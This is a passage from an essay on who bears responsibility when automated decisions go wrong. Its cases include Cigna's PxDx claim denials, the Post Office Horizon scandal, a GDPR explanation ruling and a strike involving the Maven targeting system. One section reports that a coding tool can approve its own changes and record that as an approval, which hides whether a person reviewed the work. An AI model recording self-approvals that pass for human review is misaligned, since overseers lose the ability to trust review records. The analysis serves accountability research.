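The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician himself, shows what they could miss. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because he had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to his records, so a reviewer who has the records can still get the decision wrong by applying a bad rule. Cigna estimated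 in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for claims with the right codes, and that the review happens after treatment, so no one is denied care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

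The last point hardly matters for accountability, because a list that matches codes is a rule someone wrote, whatever it is called. The description of what doctors review matters more, and it does not help Cigna much. A doctor who looks only at codes cannot tell that a clinic entered the wrong code, or that a patient's symptoms justified an unusual test. Giving the doctor more time would help only a little without the patient's record.

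### What the lawsuit has established

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The main ruling so far, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. It also found no real dispute that Cigna had refused claims from three of the six patients without using PxDx, so those three could not challenge the process.

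The other three could continue. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because its doctors approved the refusals. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicts with the plan's plain language. He also let two of the patients rely on a California law under which only a licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm.

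At that stage a judge has to assume the patients' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or that most of the refusals were wrong. It does show that a signature alone may not count as a doctor's decision. That point is useful to other claimants, though it depends on the wording of these plans and one state's law.

The evidence about the doctors' work may come out later. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the patients file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in the two cases are sharing witnesses.

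### Where review helped

Another Cigna doctor's account suggests that reviewers can catch some errors made earlier in the process. Debby Day spent nearly 15 years as a medical director there, handling cases that nurses had marked for refusal or were unsure about. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), she said that the files increasingly contained the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the form, preventing an almost certain refusal.

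Day found such errors by reading medical records, guidelines and studies, which took time. Cigna tracked how fast its doctors worked, and she said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to speed up or risk losing her job. Her account is one side of a workplace dispute, and we cannot tell from it what share of errors she caught. But it suggests how pressure to work fast could defeat review even when the reviewer is skilled and has the right documents, because a doctor who takes the time to find mistakes falls behind colleagues who don't look for them.

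*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is the best recent evidence from lending. A creditor wins a default judgment when the other side does not respond, so the reviewer may be the only person who checks the claim. The study measured reviewers' accuracy on seven requirements, such as whether the creditor can prove that it owns the debt. Reviewers were right about 78 per cent of the time without AI and at least 87 per cent with it when checking the date of the last payment and whether the deadline for suing had passed. The gain was much smaller for simple checks, such as whether the papers include a sworn declaration, on which reviewers without AI already scored 97 per cent.

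Reviewers relied slightly too much on the AI when it was wrong. In those cases, they were right slightly less often than reviewers working alone. Overall, though, the AI's help was worth having.

This task is easier for the reviewer than that of Pell's clerk, because each requirement directs attention to a particular fact that should be in the creditor's papers. A benefits office could do the same by asking its clerks, "In which fortnights did this person work, and which document shows it?" A clerk who answered honestly would find that no document on the screen shows it. The clerk would need permission to leave the question unanswered and stop the debt, but would not need to understand the software.

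### An experiment with planted errors

A better test would give working clerks realistic cases in which researchers had planted upstream errors, such as averaged incomes and mismatched files. Some clerks would see only the prepared figures, and others would also get payslips, an explanation of the software's result or more time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* proposes a similar test for hiring, which compares people working alone, people who see an AI's prediction, and people who see the prediction with reasons tied to evidence. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others.

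Such an experiment need not be very large. If 100 clerks each reviewed 40 cases, and one case in 20 contained an error, they would have 200 chances to catch an error. Splitting these evenly between two conditions would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 40 per cent from one of 60 per cent. The researchers should keep errors rare and not announce them, because clerks who expect planted errors will look harder than they do at work. They should also count how many correct results the clerks reverse.

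If clerks with payslips and enough time caught most of the planted errors, it would be fair to hold them responsible under those conditions. If they still missed most of them, no improvement in working conditions would make it fair to hold them responsible, and organisations would have to check the data before clerks reviewed individual cases. Researchers should also pay some clerks for speed and others for accuracy, which would show how much of the problem at Cigna was due to targets.

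This method works for facts, such as when someone was employed, but less well for fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that one can identify automation bias only by comparing the decision with the outcome without bias. In hiring, the software's supplier may use a statistical measure of fairness, while European discrimination law relies more on context and a judge's assessment. A recruiter who accepts the software's ranking might therefore be deferring too much by one standard but not the other.

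### Fumble bias

Even if experiments showed that reviewers could not have caught an error, people might still blame them. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts this, but her evidence came from case studies. The legal scholar Joseph Avery tested the idea on jury-eligible Americans in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2021). He uses "fumble bias" to mean a tendency to put most of the fault on a person who takes over from a machine.

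In the first experiment, 30 people read 16 short accident reports. In each, a car that normally drove itself crashed after it had signalled its driver to take over. The reports varied in how out of practice the driver was, how difficult the situation was and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (the driver alone) to 100 (the AI alone). Two further groups compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that made it.

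Avery also used a written scenario in which a judge follows a recommendation and sets bail of $40,000 for a young Black man accused of assault, although $5,000 would have been more usual. The man cannot pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dismissed. Auditors later suspect racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half read that it came from a human expert.

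| Who shares the fault | Participants | Average score (50 means equal fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver and the AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver and the company | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge and AI | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge and human expert | 65 | 46.8 |
| Judge and AI, repeated | 40 | 38.3 |
| Judge and AI, after reading about the problems of taking over | 40 | 49.4 |

Another 35 people each read about one car accident and answered questions about blame, causation and legal liability. The wording made almost no difference to their answers, and they attributed most of the blame, causation and liability to the driver.

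Avery proposes that when assigning fault, people look for someone who can act morally. Participants gave the AI an average of 18 out of 100 for moral capacity, compared with 63 for the judge and 50 for the human expert, and parties with higher scores tended to receive more fault. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation and does not explain why developers, who are people, received so little fault. Avery suggests that developers seem remote and are too numerous to picture as one person.

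In the car cases, participants blamed the driver much more than the AI. All 16 reports produced average scores below 28 when the choice was between the two, even when the driver had only moments to react. But in some reports the driver had held the wheel for half an hour or more, and blaming that driver seems fair. The bail results are weaker. Avery writes that participants "overwhelmingly" blamed the judge, which is an odd description of a score of 38. The judge also had full authority over the bail, so giving the judge a somewhat larger share of the blame is defensible. Pell's clerk has more in common with the judge than with the driver.

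The last row of the table suggests that jurors would be fairer if someone explained how hard it is to take over from a machine. But participants read a text stating very plainly that such a handover sets people up for failure, so some may have given the answer it implied. The groups were also small, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

### Blame for developers, firms and machines

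Newer experiments suggest that people assign blame differently when they learn what others did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* added a developer to stories in which a person uses an AI and harm follows. The developer had either ignored the results of safety evaluations for profit or not carried out any. Participants then rated the user as less of a cause of the harm and less blameworthy, while their judgements of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer who had carried out no evaluations about the same as the one who had ignored the results, which is relevant to managers who never ask how their software fills gaps.

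This seems to contradict Avery, whose participants blamed the driver just as much when the alternative was the developers. The results may differ because Avery changed the label on the scale but did not describe anything the developers had done wrong. If so, the clerk at the end of a chain gets the blame mainly because people have heard only about the clerk's conduct. The Florida jury that assigned Tesla a third of the fault had heard about how the company designed and introduced Autopilot. That share is about twice what Avery's participants assigned to the company on average, although a single verdict and a brief online survey are hardly comparable.

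Nguyen and colleagues review earlier studies that disagree about whether people blame machines less than humans. In one, participants blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human member when both made mistakes. In another, they blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. A third used stories based on publicised AI failures. When there was a moral violation, people saw more wrongdoing by the AI, but no more by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Blaming the software would not help Pell, because it cannot refund her.

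Interviews also suggest that people differ over whom to blame. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered cases where an AI behaved badly towards someone. Many criticised that person for not understanding the system's limits or not switching it off, and some thought the programmer was really to blame. But the people in these cases could have stopped using the AI, while a claimant like Pell cannot choose a different benefits office.

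Together, the studies support the claim that people blame the operator heavily when a sudden failure puts that person visibly in charge and nobody describes the earlier choices. They do not support the broader claim that the nearest human always gets the blame. Slow administrative failures such as Robodebt often have no moment when one person is visibly in charge.

To find out whether people assign blame according to control, researchers would have to vary control and knowledge separately in the same story. Versions of Pell's case would differ in whether the clerk's screen showed that the software had averaged Pell's income, and in whether the clerk could cancel the debt. Some participants would also read that the supplier knew about the averaging and said nothing. If people assigned blame according to control, the clerk's share should drop sharply when the clerk could neither see the error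 nor cancel the debt, even among participants who read nothing about the supplier. If it dropped only among those who read about the supplier, the remedy would be to investigate the earlier steps better.

Surveys would still leave out the managers who decide whom to discipline, and who may have reasons to protect a system they bought. A review of disciplinary files and settlements after known software failures could show whether the people punished were the ones who could have prevented the harm. Employers rarely publish such files, so an ombudsman or a court would probably have to obtain them.

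## Whether the source of an error can be traced

Even an ombudsman who obtained such files might be unable to tell which step introduced an error, and most views about who should be held accountable depend on knowing this. It would be unfair to blame Pell's clerk without knowing what the screen showed, or to blame the supplier without knowing whether its code or the office's staff averaged her income. Formulas that divide responsibility by degree require such details for every step.

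Strict liability is the exception, because if the office had to pay for every false debt whatever the cause, Pell would only have to prove that she owed nothing. The office would still have to find the faulty step to prevent more false debts or to recover money from the supplier.

The organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot think that EU law is getting better at identifying who has the duty, but that reconstructing the decision is harder. A company that uses an outside AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but may not log the model's version, the documents the model retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

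### The records needed to rebuild one decision

To rebuild the decision about Pell, an investigator would need records from several parties.

| Record | What it would show in Pell's case | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | The yearly tax total, her fortnightly reports of zero income, her payslips | Tax office, benefits office, Pell and her employer |
| Transformations | The division of $26,000 by 26 | Supplier |
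| Versions | Which release of the code ran, on which copy of the tax data | Supplier and office |
| Thresholds and settings | The $200 limit for pursuing a debt | Office |
| Review | What the clerk's screen showed, how long the clerk looked and what the clerk could change | Office, if anyone recorded it |
| Action | When the notice went out, and whether a person or the software released it | Office |

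The investigator can then run the case again. If the new run also produces a debt of $4,550, the records are probably complete. If it produces a different figure, something is missing from them, perhaps an update to the code. For a trained model, the investigator also needs a saved copy of the model as it was that day.

Cobbe and colleagues call a process *reviewable* if its records let someone examine both a single decision and the process as a whole. They propose that organisations go through the process step by step and decide in advance what to record about the software and the people who work with it. The records are mainly for overseers such as auditors and courts. Cobbe and colleagues object to making the people affected study a model themselves, since those people often have no choice about being subject to it.

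They also warn against recording or disclosing too much. An organisation can hide a fact among too many documents, deliberately or because it hasn't considered what the reader needs. Few patients could find the important page among the 2.1 million that Cigna has handed over in its lawsuit. Sometimes people cannot get the information at all. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property.

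The proposal does not fully prevent unwitting opacity, because people don't plan to record choices they haven't noticed. It would help to have a simpler rule that the software must mark every value it calculated or estimated itself, whether or not anyone considers the value important.

Cost is a poor excuse for keeping no records. If an office makes 2,000 decisions a day and stores one megabyte for each, including an image of the reviewer's screen, it needs

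2,000 × 250 = 500,000 megabytes

for a year of 250 working days, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a better objection, since the Dutch tax authority did harm partly by keeping personal data too long. But a short limit also has a price. The six months for which the EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep logs would have run out long before Michigan finished reviewing its fraud findings.

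### Horizon and the illusory shortfalls

Subpostmasters run many British post offices under contract. From about September 1999, the Post Office made them do their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable for it and sometimes prosecuted.

The figure for a shortfall proves little about its cause. Suppose a customer pays in £500 in cash and a fault makes the software record the deposit twice. The accounts then show £1,000 more cash at the branch, but the till holds only £500 more, which leaves a shortfall of £500. A theft of £500 would produce the same figure. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a log of every transaction and a list of the faults known at the time, and Fujitsu held that kind of technical evidence.

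The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce illusory losses and gains. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew this or should have known. Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system. The Post Office still maintained that the data was always accurate, and relied on it in prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013. As a result, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that had never happened.

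About 555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court, where Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main arguments. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*, the case, which ended in December 2019, proved that computer errors had caused the shortfalls. The errors could be traced, but it took a large group of claimants and a hard-fought lawsuit, and one subpostmaster alone had little chance of doing it.

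Records were missing for an older system called Capture. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how the system worked, including its faulty program and corrupted floppy disks. An organisation that has lost its records should not benefit from the loss. The government has agreed to pay compensation, but the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a conviction, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

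More than a quarter of a century after Horizon's launch, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published only the first volume of its report, which covers the human impact and compensation. This volume blames individuals as well as the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions, but leaves the detailed account of their conduct to later volumes. Williams intends to publish these together, after the people the inquiry criticises have had a chance to respond. In 2026 a parliamentary committee urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

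### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether to change this. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer was working properly. When the Law Commission consulted in 1995 on dropping that requirement, the Post Office's lawyers supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

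An average of six subpostmasters or staff a year were convicted in the seven years before Horizon, and Computer Weekly reports that the prosecution rate then rose by 766 per cent. That would mean about

6 × 8.66 ≈ 52

cases a year. It is close to the average implied by the figure of more than 900 wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015 from BCS (2025), the professional body for IT. But the rise cannot show how much the new presumption mattered, because Horizon began producing false shortfalls at about the same time.

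The presumption may not have caused all the damage, either. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published by Post Office Scandal, reports that its writer knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. It may still have had an effect if prosecutors did not try to prove that Horizon worked because they knew nobody would ask. But most of those who had to cover false shortfalls were never convicted. For them, the contract and the lack of access to Fujitsu's evidence probably mattered more than a rule about criminal trials.

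Successive governments have resisted change because almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, and prosecutors might then have to prove that every phone and till is reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, replied in the March debate that other countries manage. He said that, according to a letter from the minister, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. The old English rule did not solve the problem. A reader of Post Office Scandal with long experience as an expert witness recalls a case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer.

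Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment, and Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill became law in May without the amendment.

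Changing the procedural rules may achieve less than campaigners hope. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, did not discuss computer evidence at its June meeting, according to its *Minutes* (2026). At the same meeting it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption, which appears to be still in force, also comes from the common law, so the committee might reach the same conclusion about it. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has held back a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

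The British government wants any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, not what a device merely records, according to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a notice to expert witnesses. In cases like Pell's, an averaged income would count as generated, but a mistyped tax number might not. A new criminal rule also would not apply to a dispute over a benefit debt, which is why Arbuthnot asked for changes to civil procedure as well.

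In the debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people can challenge a system they cannot examine. Abolishing the presumption would help them only if the other side also had to produce its records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to this, because a manufacturer that withholds relevant evidence has to disprove a defect.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the right to an explanation

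In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court considered what a company must disclose about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that CK was not creditworthy enough. CK asked the agency how it reached this result. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the finding, and the dispute reached the EU court.

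The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that this requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can check the data and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

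Pell would see the mistake at once if the office gave her such an explanation: "We recorded an income of $1,000 in each fortnight of your claim, and with an income of zero you would owe nothing." This works only if the explanation includes the prepared data exactly as the software used it.

The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude disclosure when a trade secret is involved. This is better than leaving the decision to the company, but CK still depends on an official with the time and expertise to examine the material.

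The ruling has two limits. First, the right covers only decisions that count as automated under Article 22, so an organisation may be able to avoid it if a person was meaningfully involved. Second, a company can describe what it did only if it kept a record. If the supplier has overwritten the version of the model that scored CK, the company can only give its best guess about how the score was produced.

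### What an approval proves

Records of human review can also mislead, because the ritual review that Romanchuk and Bondar describe leaves the same signature as a careful one. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined this problem in software development, where AI agents now write code and propose changes that someone has to approve. They compared the documentation of four such tools with the terms of service that determine who is responsible for the output. The 121 items they collected include 18 policy documents from seven providers.

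The most striking example is Cursor, a coding tool. Its terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation says it can evaluate a change itself and record the result as an approval if the risk is below a level someone has set. An investigator who finds an approval therefore can't assume that a person made the judgement. Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation that shows whether users carried out the checks the terms require. They add that the problem is older than AI, since approvals never recorded what the reviewer understood.

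These findings concern what companies publish and don't measure how programmers behave. Claims that something is missing from documentation are also easy to get wrong. Other readers refuted five of the study's eight original claims of this kind, and Farrag and Saber revised the paper and reported this in the abstract.

A benefits office could avoid the ambiguity by recording whether a person or software approved each result, which documents were on the screen and how long they were open. The time would be useful mainly as a warning, since two seconds is strong evidence that a clerk did not read a file. A longer time, such as ten minutes, is only weak evidence of reading, because a clerk can leave a file open while doing something else.

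### Finding the decisive step

Even complete records do not show which step mattered most. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviews evidence on AI agents that write software and finds that many failures that seem to come from the model start elsewhere in the system. Jarmak recommends looking for the first upstream failure that links the visible defects. A counterfactual test, much like the courts' but-for test, helps separate a plausible cause from a symptom.

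Applied to Pell, the test gives a fairly clear answer.

| Change to one step | Result |
|---|---|
| Use her true income for each fortnight | No debt and no notice |
| Raise the threshold from $200 to $5,000 | No notice, but the false debt stays on file |
| Hold the notice until the clerk has checked the case | The clerk sees the same averaged income and probably confirms the debt |
| Have the clerk cancel the debt | Pell owes nothing, but other people's incomes are still averaged |

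Only the first change removes both the false income and its consequences. The test requires the payslips and the right version of the code, and an investigator who has them could run it in an afternoon.

The answer still depends on where the list of steps begins. If it begins with the framing of the question, the first failure is in the framing, and attention moves from the supplier to the managers. Like the but-for test, this test also works poorly when two errors were each enough to cause the harm. It can narrow an inquiry, but someone still has to judge which choices were unreasonable. Jarmak would keep humans in control of assigning causes.

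Under Jarmak's principle, a person who checks a faulty result becomes responsible for it only if they have control over what happens next. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, in which the reviewer can record a rejection but the action may go ahead anyway, from an effective gate, in which a rejection stops the action. The staff in Michigan's collections unit lacked even an advisory role. They could hear a complaint but not stop collection, so handling the cases did not make them responsible for the fraud findings.

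Pell's clerk does control a gate, because cancelling the debt stops collection. But Jarmak notes that a reviewer can seem ineffective when the interface hides the evidence needed for a judgement. The clerk should therefore be responsible for the averaging error only if the records show that the clerk could have seen it, or could easily have asked for the document that revealed it. This rule is sensible, but it gives an office a reason to put every document on the screen and then claim that the clerk could have read them all. The record of time spent would help expose that tactic.

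### The strike on a school in Minab

The same questions arise in a dispute over a military strike in 2026. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February, Maven, an American targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

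These explanations point to different people. Outdated intelligence is an error from early in the process, which suggests looking first at whoever maintained the target records. Ignored warnings would shift attention to the officers who received them. Over-reliance on AI could be the fault of individual reviewers or of commanders who set a pace that left no time for checks. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average is for the whole campaign and does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

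Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This could be true even if the system contributed to the strike, because software can process an old record as its designers intended. Palantir might still share responsibility if the display did not show the record's age. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

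To settle the dispute, investigators would need to know the date of the intelligence on the building, the software version, what the operators saw, any warnings they received, who approved the strike, and how long approval took. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not check the officials' accounts or Palantir's denial.
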